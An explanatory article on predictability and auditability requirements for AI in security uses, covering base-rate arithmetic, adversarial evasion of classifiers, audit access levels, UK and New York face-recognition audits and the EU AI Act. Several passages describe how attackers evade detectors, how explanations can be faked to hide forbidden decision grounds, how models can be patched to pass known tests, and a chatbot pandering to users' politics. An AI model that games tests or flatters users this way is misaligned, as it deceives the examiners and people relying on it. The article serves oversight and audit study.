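# Predictability and auditability requirements for AI systems in security applications

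## What makes a security application different

Predictability and auditability requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) in security are the laws, technical standards and working practices meant to let people foresee how a security system will behave and check afterwards what it did. A system is predictable to the extent that a given person can foresee a given aspect of its behaviour under stated conditions. It is auditable if an independent examiner can establish what it did and whether it met a stated requirement. One could require both properties of any machine that helps decide what happens to people, but they are harder to achieve in security because some of the people the system deals with want it to fail.

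A security application is a use of AI to detect, identify or respond to people who have a reason to defeat it. In airport baggage screening, for example, software marks shapes in X-ray images that resemble weapons or explosives so that a screener can open the bag. A border or aviation authority computes a traveller risk score from booking and travel data to help decide whom its officers will question. Police face recognition software compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist and alerts officers when a face is similar enough to one on the list. A malware detector classifies a computer file as malicious or harmless, usually without a person watching.

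Software that looks for tumours in chest X-rays does much the same kind of computation as the baggage scanner, but it is not a security application, because no attacker is studying the software to evade it. The boundary is not perfectly sharp. A loan applicant may give slightly misleading answers on a form that an algorithm will score, and to that extent the bank has an attacker too.

### The criteria of Bostrom and Yudkowsky

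*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) begins with a bank's loan algorithm. Nick Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford and Eliezer Yudkowsky a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that when an algorithm takes over people's work that has a social dimension, it inherits the social requirements that applied to those people. The text circulated as a draft in 2011, and Cambridge University Press published it as a chapter in 2014.

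Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe a bank that uses an algorithm to approve or reject applicants. The algorithm is not given the applicants' race, yet approvals of black applicants keep falling, and a trial with ten equally qualified applicants confirms that it accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why, but if it is a decision tree, an auditor may discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born or once lived in poor districts. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore argue that algorithms should be transparent to inspection. They add that algorithms should be predictable to the people they govern, as courts are when they follow precedent, and that it should be possible to find the person responsible when a system fails.

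They also demand robustness against manipulation. Their example is a machine vision system that scans airport luggage for bombs, which must withstand people who deliberately search for its flaws. Such people could look for a shape that, placed next to a pistol in a suitcase, would stop the system from recognising the pistol. The passage closes with a list of criteria: responsibility, transparency, auditability, incorruptibility, predictability, and a tendency not to make innocent victims "scream with helpless frustration". The list includes "incorruptibility" where one would expect robustness against manipulation, and the only support given for auditability is the auditor in the loan case.

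Most of the reasons that Bostrom and Yudkowsky give concern people subject to a system's decisions: the rejected applicant who cannot learn why, the citizen who needs to plan, and the person looking for somebody to answer for a mistake. Only the luggage scanner example concerns attackers. They do not discuss whether the two sets of reasons might conflict. Such conflicts may be rare in a loan office, but an airport scanner screens smugglers along with everyone else, and a traveller who can predict which bags it will flag can more easily pack one that it will not.

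The chapter's remark that robustness against manipulation was an ordinary criterion in information security but a rare one in machine learning journals is now dated. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a survey published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that more than 11,354 items on attacks against machine learning were posted on one preprint server alone between 2021 and July 2024.

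### Thresholds and rare threats

All four systems contain a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories such as "threat" and "harmless". Most classifiers first compute a score. The operator chooses an alarm threshold, and any score above it raises an alarm. Two numbers describe the result:

- detection rate = threats flagged ÷ all threats
- false alarm rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases

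Lowering the threshold for flagging a case catches more threats but also flags more harmless cases, and raising it does the reverse. A better classifier can catch more threats while flagging fewer harmless cases, but the operator of any given classifier has to trade one against the other. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, applied this reasoning to air passenger screening and concluded that choosing an acceptable trade-off is inherently a subjective value judgement. Analysts can use statistics to work out the consequences of a chosen trade-off.

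Suppose a million passengers go through the scanners, ten of them carry a threat, and the system has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The ten threats produce 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alarms on average. The other 999,990 passengers produce 999,990 × 0.01, or about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand points to a threat.

The general formula shows which number matters. If *p* is the share of passengers who carry a threat (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are true is

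*dp* ÷ (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When real threats are rare (*p* is tiny), the share of alarms that are true depends mostly on the false alarm rate, *f*. Perfect detection would only raise the number of true alarms from 9.5 to 10. For half of the alarms to be true, *f* would have to fall from one in a hundred to about one in 105,000.

Reading a 1% error rate as a 99% chance that a flagged person is guilty is the base-rate fallacy. The digital-rights group epicenter.works uses the fallacy to argue against mass screening of airline passenger records in *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*. In its example, a system that errs 1% of the time searches a city of a million people for 100 terrorists and raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Stefan Axelsson described the same problem in computer security in 2000, for intrusion detection, the search for attacks in network traffic. Erbacher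 (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, estimated the workload for a network that receives 2.5 trillion bytes a day, with a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of data packets and analysts who can each examine 12 alarms an hour. The detector would raise more than 440,000 false alarms an hour, which would require nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. The calculation is harsh because it assumes that an analyst opens every flagged packet, but Erbacher responds that researchers often claim most false alarms are easy to dismiss but never test this.

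A system can be acceptable even if most of its alarms are false. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* points out that most fire alarms are false too, and that people put up with them because the inconvenience is small. Ten thousand bag searches among a million passengers may be tolerable, but ten thousand arrests would not be. Still, the calculation shows that a system should not be judged by its detection rate alone. For this reason, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends that researchers report both the detection rate, which it calls recall, and precision, the share of alarms that are true. The airport system above has a recall of 95% and a precision of about 0.1%.

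Some systems do far better than 1%. London's police counted ten false alerts among more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, a rate of 0.0003%, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). At that rate, the million passengers would set off about three false alarms instead of 10,000. Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The overall rate does not show how the errors fall between groups. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the ten people were black. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

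The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each use of the cameras with the threshold (0.64 every time), the size of the watchlist, the alerts and an estimate of the faces seen. It doesn't record how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert, so readers can calculate the false alarm rate but not the detection rate, which is the other half of the trade-off. The very low count of false alerts could come from a high threshold that also lets many wanted people through.

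Even a false alarm rate is ambiguous unless its denominator is stated. In Croydon on 9 January 2026, the system raised nine alerts among some 7,720 faces, and one was false. The force reports this as a false alert rate of 0.01%, the share of all faces, but it is 11% of alerts. Croydon is not typical, since most deployments on the list had no false alert. Erbacher found intrusion detection researchers using "false alarm rate" for both of these quantities, and even for the share of attacks that raised no alarm.

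### Errors by chance and errors that an attacker seeks out

Detection and false alarm rates are averages over a sample of test cases. They predict later performance well if later cases resemble the sample. For example, a scanner that misses 5% of the weapons in a test will miss about 5% of similar weapons whose owners packed them without considering the scanner. These errors occur by chance, and an operator can plan for them as an insurer plans for fires.

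An attacker looks for a case that the system gets wrong rather than picking one at random, and once he finds it he can reuse it or share it. For example, two scanners could both score 95% on a test that contains twenty kinds of weapon in equal numbers. The first misses each kind at random one time in twenty, while the second always catches nineteen kinds and always misses the twentieth. A smuggler gains nothing by choosing his weapon carefully against the first scanner, but if he learns which kind the second one misses, he can get through every time by carrying it.

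Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the system misses a threat in the form *x*. A conventional test estimates the mean of *m*(*x*) over the forms in its sample. The attacker seeks the maximum of *m*(*x*) over all the forms he can produce, and a low mean barely limits that maximum. The form that reaches it may not be in the sample. A test set made from ordinary luggage would not contain Bostrom and Yudkowsky's pistol-hiding shape, because nobody packs it by accident, so the scanner's score would be the same whether or not the flaw existed.

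Malware detection offers some evidence of how misleading an average can be. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on 2.6 million files collected over 52 weeks and tested it on 606,000 files from the next 12 weeks. The classifier detected 94.48% of the malicious files at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms. The paper also collected 6,315 malicious files that all of the roughly 70 antivirus products on a public scanning service missed at first, but that at least five products recognised a month or more later.

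ROC AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious file a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It was 0.9969 for ordinary malware and 0.9542 for the evasive files, which means the classifier ranked about 3 pairs in 1,000 wrongly in the ordinary test and about 46 in 1,000 in the evasive one. A second measure, which summarises precision across thresholds, fell much further, from 0.9971 to 0.5722, partly because the evasive test had 48 harmless files for every malicious one, while the ordinary test had equal numbers.

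These files had evaded commercial products, but nobody had designed them to evade this classifier. An attacker who targeted it directly could probably do more damage than the figures show.

Attackers outside the laboratory do search for ways to fool AI systems, often crudely. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages whose operators passed 4,600 doubtful cases to human analysts. Researchers identified 100 of these as deliberate attempts to mislead the detector, made with simple changes to images and no mathematical optimisation. ID.me, a company that verifies identities by face for American state agencies, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, though the figure does not show how many succeeded.

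The difficulty of the search depends partly on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker prepares the input with full knowledge of the model's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs to the model and observe its outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the input on a substitute model and then uses it against the real one. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly as a worst case, while Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only an ordinary user's access. That access differs between the four examples. A malware writer can buy a copy of a detector and test files on it in private, whereas a smuggler who tests a suitcase at an airport risks arrest each time.

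### Who wants to know what

The vendor, which builds and sells the system, wants to know how the system performs outside in-house tests and which failures customers and courts will hold against the company. It also has trade secrets to keep. The operator is the airport, border agency, police force or company that runs the system. It wants to know how many alarms its staff will have to clear, what the system is likely to miss, and in what conditions the vendor's figures no longer hold.

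The operator's staff also have an interest in avoiding blame. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that an official who will be personally blamed if an override goes wrong would much rather blame the machine. A screener who waves through a flagged bag, for example, risks blame that he would avoid by opening it. An examiner can therefore learn little from the presence of a human check without knowing how often staff disagree with the system and what happens to them when they do.

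An examiner may be a regulator, an auditor or a court-appointed expert. The examiner wants to establish what the system did, on a particular occasion or over a period, and compare that with a requirement written beforehand. This requires records and access that the vendor and the operator control, and either may have something to lose from the result.

The people governed by a security system include passengers, passers-by, and honest programmers whose files a malware detector blocks. They want to know what will bring them under suspicion, why it happened if it did, and who can put it right, but few of them care about the detection rate. An attacker wants to know which inputs get through and whether a weakness that worked last month still works. Attackers have good reason to pose as one of the people governed, and a notice explaining to travellers what raises a risk score will reach attackers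 too.

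## What auditability means

An audit compares what a system did with what it should have done. For someone outside the operator's organisation to make that comparison, four conditions have to hold:

- a record of what happened, such as the images a scanner received, the scores it gave, the threshold and software version in use, and what the screener did next
- access for the examiner to that record, and to the system, its documents and its staff where the record is not enough
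- a requirement, written beforehand, to judge the record against
- independence, meaning that the examiner does not work for the operator and has nothing to lose by reporting a failure

Suppose passengers complain that an airport's scanner flags bags on flights to one country far more often than others. If the airport deletes its images and scores every night, nobody can check whether the passengers are right. If it keeps them but won't show them to anybody, the passengers still can't find out. An examiner who gets the data may find that the scanner flags those bags twice as often, but if no rule limits such differences, he can report the difference but can't say whether the airport did anything wrong. And if the examiner is the airport's own head of security, the passengers have little reason to believe him when he clears the airport.

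An auditable scanner may still perform terribly, since an audit may establish that it misses half the guns. If a scanner can't be audited, nobody outside can tell whether it works, even if it works perfectly well. The auditor in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's loan example had access and a requirement, but they did not discuss who employs the auditor or whether the bank kept its files. In police face recognition, much of what auditors have found wrong concerns the files.

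### Transparency, explainability and traceability

People often use "auditability" interchangeably with three other words, but a system can have any one of those three properties without the other two. Transparency is disclosure of information about a system to a stated audience. A company that publishes the complete code of its malware detector is transparent to everyone. But if its customers' copies keep no log, nobody can determine after an infection which version was running or what score it gave the file. Nobody can tell from a few million published numbers why the detector let the file through, either.

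Explainability is the ability of a system, or a tool attached to it, to give reasons a person can follow for an output. For example, a border agency's software might show an officer which facts about a booking raised a traveller's score, then clear the display when the next traveller steps up. If the agency neither stores nor publishes anything, the officer gets an explanation that no one can check later.

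Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how a system was functioning at a given time. If an airport stores every image, score, threshold and software version from a scanner on a locked server, its engineers can work out what the scanner was doing at 9.40 on a particular morning. They can do this even if the scanner's neural network produces no explanations for its scores and the airport discloses nothing to the public.

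Auditability requires traceability, because the examiner needs the record, but it does not require public disclosure or explanations. An inspector with a security clearance could compare the airport scanner's stored decisions with a written limit on false alarms and report to a minister in secret. The scanner would be auditable even if nobody could explain its alarms. Public disclosure is also not sufficient for an audit, since the Metropolitan Police's published list of camera deployments cannot be used to audit the detection rate.

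### What an examiner can learn from each kind of access

How much an examiner can establish depends on the access that the vendor and the operator allow. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies this access with the same terms used for attacks. Black-box access again means queries only, while white-box access includes the weights (the numbers that the model learned in training) and everything the model computes from them. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, source code, training data, the developer's own test results and details of how the operator uses the system. This category also includes help from the developer's staff.

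| Access | What the examiner can do | Example for face recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Run test sets; search by hand or by program for inputs that fail | Compare error rates for women and men on photographs of known people |
| Model internals | All of the above; use the internals to steer the search for failures; study what the model represents; retrain it to bring out hidden abilities | Search systematically for changes to an image that make the software miss a known face |
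| Documents and staff | Examine training data, methods, code, earlier tests and conditions of use | Find out who compiles the watchlist and whether the vendor already knew of a weakness |

White-box access to a model does not include the system's documentation. An examiner with all the weights of a face recognition model can't tell from them who chose the alarm threshold or how a name gets onto the watchlist.

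Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. An examiner can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. Testing can expose failures, but without further assumptions no finite number of queries can prove that there are none. In image recognition, an examiner with access to the system's internals can compute how each small change to an image would affect the system's score and use this to guide the search for failures, which works much better than unguided search.

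A model's internals can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. In the paper's example, an auditor checks whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against pandering than a set of inoffensive answers. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models remains unsolved.

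mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a practising auditor's reply published within weeks of the paper, rejects all five of its objections to black-box audits. On this view, an audit has to determine whether something is going wrong, and the engineers who will repair the system should find the faulty component. An auditor who also did repairs would have a conflict of interest, since he would gain from finding problems, or from finding only those he could fix. A black-box auditor also does not have to guess which inputs are relevant. The blog's author uses all available historical data and looks at how the system treated actual people. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, the auditor does not need to care about its underlying reasoning.

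The disagreement is partly about words. Casper and colleagues picture an examiner who designs and submits inputs, while the blogger works from files on past cases. For a lender or a hospital, those files are strong evidence because they show whom the system dealt with and what it decided. They are weaker evidence in security, where past cases include few of the inputs a future attacker will choose. Outcomes are often missing too. For example, an airport has no record of the guns its scanner failed to detect.

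*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an examiner needs more access. Queries give concrete evidence about the particular system under examination, work on any kind of model, and let the examiner try cases that haven't arisen yet. The paper also holds that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim seems too strong for security applications, because the same face recognition model may perform quite differently in an office test and behind a street camera in the rain, with another threshold and another watchlist. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

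Much of the dispute over what access an examiner needs disappears once the requirement is specific. To check whether a face recognition system makes more errors with women than with men, an examiner needs to query it with a suitable set of photographs. If the requirement is that no disguise defeats the system, the examiner should have its internals, though even these will provide evidence rather than proof. If officers must look at both faces before they stop anyone, the examiner has to read the logs and talk to the officers, because neither queries nor internals will show whether they looked.

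Vendors have an interest in how much access auditors get. In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the European Union's AI law, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. They also ask auditors to disclose their access and methods. This is a sensible minimum, because a report of no problems means little unless the reader knows what the auditor could examine.

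### Why an explanation can mislead an examiner

Most classifiers produce a score without a reason. To get a reason, someone must then run a second program that estimates which features of the input affected the score. If that program can only query the classifier, it changes parts of the input and measures how the score changes.

Explanations can mislead even when everyone is honest. Suppose a traveller risk model flags a man who paid cash and booked on the day of departure, and that these two facts nearly always occur together in the agency's data. The explanation program changes one fact at a time, so it generates hypothetical travellers who paid cash but booked six months ahead. The model was trained on very few such cases, and the scores it gives them may have little to do with why it flagged the real traveller. Casper and colleagues report that many black-box explanation techniques are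 misleading because they don't reliably identify which features caused the output.

The invented travellers look different from real ones, so a dishonest vendor could in principle build a system that judges them on legitimate grounds while still judging real people on a forbidden one. The examiner would then receive a legitimate-sounding explanation that hides the real cause of the decision. Casper and colleagues cite earlier work showing that adversaries can exploit explanation methods to produce misleading explanations for harmful decisions.

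Language models introduce another version of the problem. They can write a fluent justification for any decision, but that justification is more output from the same model, and Casper and colleagues report that such justifications tend not to match the reasoning that produced the decision.

Tools that use the model's internals give examiners more methods, but they are also imperfect. An examiner should therefore treat an explanation as a claim to test. If cash payment supposedly raised the traveller's score, the examiner can search the records for travellers who differed only in how they paid and compare their scores. This test requires records, so an explanation is least useful when there is no log, which is also when examiners are most tempted to rely on one.

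The mathbabe post dismisses explanations of algorithms as almost always nonsense and recommends testing for harm to people instead. This is good advice for an examiner who has to judge thousands of decisions, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know why an officer just stopped him, because average results don't explain individual decisions.

### Bridges v South Wales Police

South Wales Police began a trial of live face recognition in 2017. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff who was not on a watchlist, was near the cameras twice and sued. By April 2019 the force had used the system about 50 times. It may have scanned some 500,000 faces, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020). A lower court dismissed the claim, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld it on three of five grounds.

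One of these grounds was the lack of clear guidance on where officers could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist, which the judges found left the police too much discretion. Without clear requirements, an examiner would also have had trouble showing that a deployment broke one. The court also found the force's data protection assessment deficient. It did not object to the technology as such, and considered its use proportionate because the potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor.

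Another ground was bias. British public authorities have an equality duty to consider how a policy might affect people of different races and sexes. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020) held that the force had breached this duty because it never satisfied itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The judges had no evidence that the software was biased, but they said the force could not rely on this absence of evidence because the duty exists to make authorities find out.

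One of the force's officers had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 false, and saw no bias. Among the false alerts, 124 concerned men and 84 concerned women. Comparing false alarm rates also requires knowing how many men and women walked past. If the crowd was half female, the rate was about 48% higher for men. If it was one-fifth female, the rate was 2.7 times as high for women. The force could not know the proportion of women, because the system almost immediately deleted the faces of people who caused no alert. The figures on race were even less informative, since only about five of the 290 alerts concerned anyone who was not "white north European".

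Deleting bystanders' faces was a good privacy safeguard, but it also destroyed the record needed to check for bias. The court accepted that the force could not have this information but still insisted that someone had to test for bias. A controlled test solves the problem because the tester knows who is in the sample, and the police can keep deleting bystanders' faces. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police have since tested their technology with the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute.

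The other obstacle was access to the training data. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, said that nobody could rule out bias without examining the data's make-up. The vendor's witness said that the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the details were commercially sensitive. The court thought the vendor's refusal to disclose them might be understandable, but held that it did not excuse the police, because a public authority cannot delegate its equality duty.

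Jain probably asked for more than was necessary. The training data might explain a bias, but a police force can detect a difference in error rates just by querying the system, if it has a suitable set of test faces. The judgment is consistent with this, because the court required the police to take reasonable steps and did not say what access they must obtain.

The lower court was reassured by the rule that an officer must confirm each match before anyone acts on it. The Court of Appeal found the rule insufficient because people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying strangers, and because the complaint was that the force had not informed itself about its software.

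*Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) describes the underlying problem as who should bear the burden of testing, the government or the person affected. After Bridges, the government bears at least part of that burden, which is sensible because a passer-by has neither the software nor the records. The police have since had more success defending their rules in court. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, a court found that the London force's policy contains clear and precise safeguards and complies with human rights law. That judgment establishes that a requirement exists, but someone has to examine what officers do to find out whether they follow it.

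### The British audits

In 2025, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited police use of live face recognition and retrospective face recognition, in which police compare an image from an investigation with stored photographs. According to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition*, every force in England and Wales uses the retrospective kind. It gets less public attention than cameras in the street, but the auditors found it in a worse state than live recognition.

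By August 2026 the ICO had completed five audits, covering Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire, Greater Manchester, and South Wales and Gwent together. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* counts 107 recommendations. The forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access, and it suits an examination of data protection. However, a demonstration is a poor substitute for querying the system, because the operator chooses what to show.

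The ICO was independent of the police, but its audits depended on their consent. Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* reported that the ICO agreed the scope with the South Wales and Gwent forces. Data protection law imposed a requirement, and the forces generally had a documented legal basis for what they did. However, Greater Manchester had no policy for face searches of the Police National Database, the shared store of custody photographs, and had not defined the staff roles. The ICO rated Greater Manchester's assurance for retrospective searches as "limited".

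The forces met the record-keeping condition least well. The ICO said they urgently needed clear records of what personal information they use, where it comes from and who receives it. It also told them to check that their systems are accurate and to reduce the risk of bias. The faults lay in the forces' records, rules and supervision, and don't show that the algorithms were bad. Where a force had not checked its software's accuracy, a reader can't tell from the audit whether the software works well.

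Essex Police paused its live facial recognition cameras before the auditors arrived because it had identified potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Biometric Update reported that a document from the force had shown just one false match in 383,000 scans. That result is compatible with the force's concerns, because a single false match can't reveal a difference between groups or show whom the system fails to recognise.

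#### The bias that a laboratory found

In the case of the national database, by contrast, the algorithm was at fault. Police have been able to run face searches on the database since 2013, and they use an algorithm that the Home Office bought from Cognitec, according to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm and found that in some circumstances it was more likely to wrongly include people from certain demographic groups in the search results, Infosecurity Magazine reported. A person wrongly included may become a suspect if the investigator is careless.

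Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* dates the discovery of the bias to 2024 and says the match threshold changed as a result. The finding was published on 5 December 2025, according to the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025). The ICO, the data protection regulator, then asked for "urgent clarity", which suggests that it had not been fully informed. The laboratory had the access and independence to detect the bias, but audit findings must also reach the people who can act on them. The Home Office and police chiefs have since introduced staff training, oversight reports and equality assessments, and they plan to replace the algorithm.

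Reading policies and interviewing officers would probably never have revealed this bias, while a laboratory test would not reveal that Greater Manchester lacked a policy. Of the British examinations described here, only the laboratory test found a failure in the algorithm itself.

#### The Metropolitan Police and the forces' own auditors

The ICO's audit of the Metropolitan Police appeared in November 2026. According to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*, it contained 11 recommendations on live face recognition and 18 on retrospective searches, including all three marked as urgent. Both uses still received an overall assurance rating of "reasonable".

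The auditors could judge the force against its policies and impact assessments, and they had access to its staff, but the records were again inadequate. Staff said that they searched the national database only when the force's internal system found no match, but documentation of this practice was lacking. The force did not officially record how many officers had completed the training for live cameras. The auditors also could not confirm that anyone followed the rules on deleting the images that investigators submit for a search, so an outsider couldn't establish whether the force had kept those images unlawfully. The account of the audit mentions no fault in the matching algorithms.

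Police forces also have to audit 1% of their own retrospective search records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* gives the results from a November 2026 police inspectorate report, which used figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council. Of 43 forces, 12 could show that they had done the checks. Two of these had audited the correct number of files and ten had audited more than they needed to. Of the rest, seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who couldn't get into the national database, and 22 sent incomplete figures or none.

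An auditor without access to the database is a fairly clear example of a missing condition. But even complete returns would not have satisfied the independence condition, because each force appoints its own auditor. The requirement was also weak. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a statement from the inspectorate HMICFRS, reports that forces rely on limited national guidance and that no comprehensive law governs the technology, though the government now plans one.

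Poor records also prevent the police from showing that the searches are worth making. Forces request more than 300,000 a year, but the inspectors found that forces generally could not demonstrate an improvement in performance, Biometric Update reported. In a small number of cases, the inspectors also found, officers relied too heavily on a match, which the software is designed to offer only as a lead, and took inappropriate action.

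### The New York inspector general

The New York Police Department (NYPD) says that it does not use face recognition in real time and that a match alone cannot justify an arrest. Its policy requires a colleague to review each candidate match and a supervisor to approve it before it goes to the investigator. In August 2025 the Legal Aid Society asked the city's police inspector general to investigate whether the department was following its rules (*Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies*, 2025). The inspector general reported in November 2026.

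The NYPD's Facial Identification Section carried out about 26,000 analyses in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*. A separate unit, the Intelligence Division, marked about 33% of the searches it recorded in 2024 and 2025 as not reviewed by a supervisor.

The division had recorded that the reviews were missing, so an outsider could count them. Reviews by colleagues were harder to audit. Authorised units had failed to document them, so an examiner can't tell whether anyone checked those matches. The inspector general also noted that the written rules on supervisory review were ambiguous, so it would be wrong to say that a third of the searches broke them.

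The department's records were least complete for searches run by other agencies. The logs contained 98 approved requests to US Customs and Border Protection between October 2023 and October 2025. They contained no refusals and little explanation for the approvals, which did not follow the policy then in force. The inspector general's report doesn't identify which systems or photograph collections the border agency searched. In another case, an NYPD investigator got a fire department official to search for a pro-Palestinian demonstrator with Clearview AI, a commercial face search service. A judge later found that this clearly contravened NYPD policy. Even complete logs of a department's own software can omit searches that officers informally ask people elsewhere to run.

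The inspector general was independent of the police, as part of the city's Department of Investigation, and had access to police logs. Disclosure to the public has been a longer struggle. The NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022), a review under the city's surveillance disclosure law, had already criticized the police for grouping related tools in a way that limited public oversight. In 2026 the police department's posted policy still named its face recognition vendors but not their products. The police use three products, with different algorithms and photograph collections, so a reader of the policy can't tell which accuracy tests apply.

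The investigators also found that the software had image-editing tools the policy did not allow, including a paintbrush. Officials acknowledged that some former staff had edited images extensively before searching, but said current staff do not. When an image has been edited, the algorithm compares a face that is partly the work of whoever edited it. An examiner who later repeats the search with the original photograph may get different candidates and not know why, unless the department has kept both versions, as a 2025 city law now requires.

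As in most of the British audits, the failures were in record-keeping and supervision, and the published findings do not show that the algorithms performed badly. The department would have struggled to notice if they had. The NYPD's published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), states that the department revised the section on unequal effects in November 2023 to reflect major improvements in accuracy. But the inspector general found no routine process for reviewing new federal test results for the department's algorithms. A vendor's update can change how accurate the software is and for whom, so the department may be relying on test results for a version it no longer runs.

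## What laws and standards require

The auditors who examined police face recognition in Britain and New York often had no clear requirement to judge it against. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a detailed attempt to write such requirements into law. It regulates companies that sell AI systems in the EU, which it calls "providers", and organisations that use them there, which it calls "deployers". The heaviest duties apply to systems classed as high-risk.

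### Which security systems the AI Act covers

The traveller risk score and police face recognition fall squarely in the high-risk class, but the baggage scanner and the malware detector do not. Annex III of the Act lists remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance without their active involvement), systems that assess the security risk posed by someone who wants to enter a member state, and police tools such as those that judge the reliability of evidence. The EU's top court has separately restricted how authorities may screen airline passenger data.

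Baggage scanners come under a separate regulation on aviation security. Officials who write equipment specifications under that regulation must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account, but the Act does not directly bind scanner vendors. Most malware detectors also fall outside the high-risk class, because the Act's preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure. They come under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. The AI Act's duty to resist manipulation therefore does not cover most malware detectors, although they are the only one of the four systems that attackers can buy and test in private.

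Police also may not use live face recognition in public places unless they are searching for particular victims or missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or looking for suspects in certain serious crimes. Even then, the country must have passed a law allowing it, and a judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand.

The Act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. An intelligence service can run face recognition software for national security without meeting any of the Act's requirements, but if it lends the software to the police for an ordinary murder inquiry, the Act covers that use.

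### When the duties begin

Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a few days before then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to its preamble, technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Omnibus delayed Articles 12 to 15 and Article 26, which contain the main duties for logs, information, human oversight, robustness and operators, but did not change their text.

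| Date | What applies from then, or by then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's scope, including the military exclusion, and the ban on most live face recognition by police |
| 2 August 2025 | Confidentiality rules (Article 78) |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own, including registration (Article 49) |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as face recognition and traveller risk scores |
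| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI safety components in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for older AI components of the EU's large border and police databases |

Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended Article 113 and gives the application date for confidentiality and the general application date of August 2026.

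The August 2030 deadline weakens the December 2027 one. If a police force starts using a face recognition system in November 2027 and nobody changes its design significantly, the force has until August 2030 to comply. Forces that want to delay the new duties therefore have a reason to buy early.

The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, but the duty to register is in Section 5, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. The rules that decide whether a system is high-risk are in Section 1 and do not apply until December 2027. Until then, it is hard to see what a vendor of a police system would have to register.

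### What vendors and operators must do

Article 12 makes traceability a legal requirement for high-risk systems, which must be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs should help people notice when a system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, and help the vendor and the operator monitor how it works.

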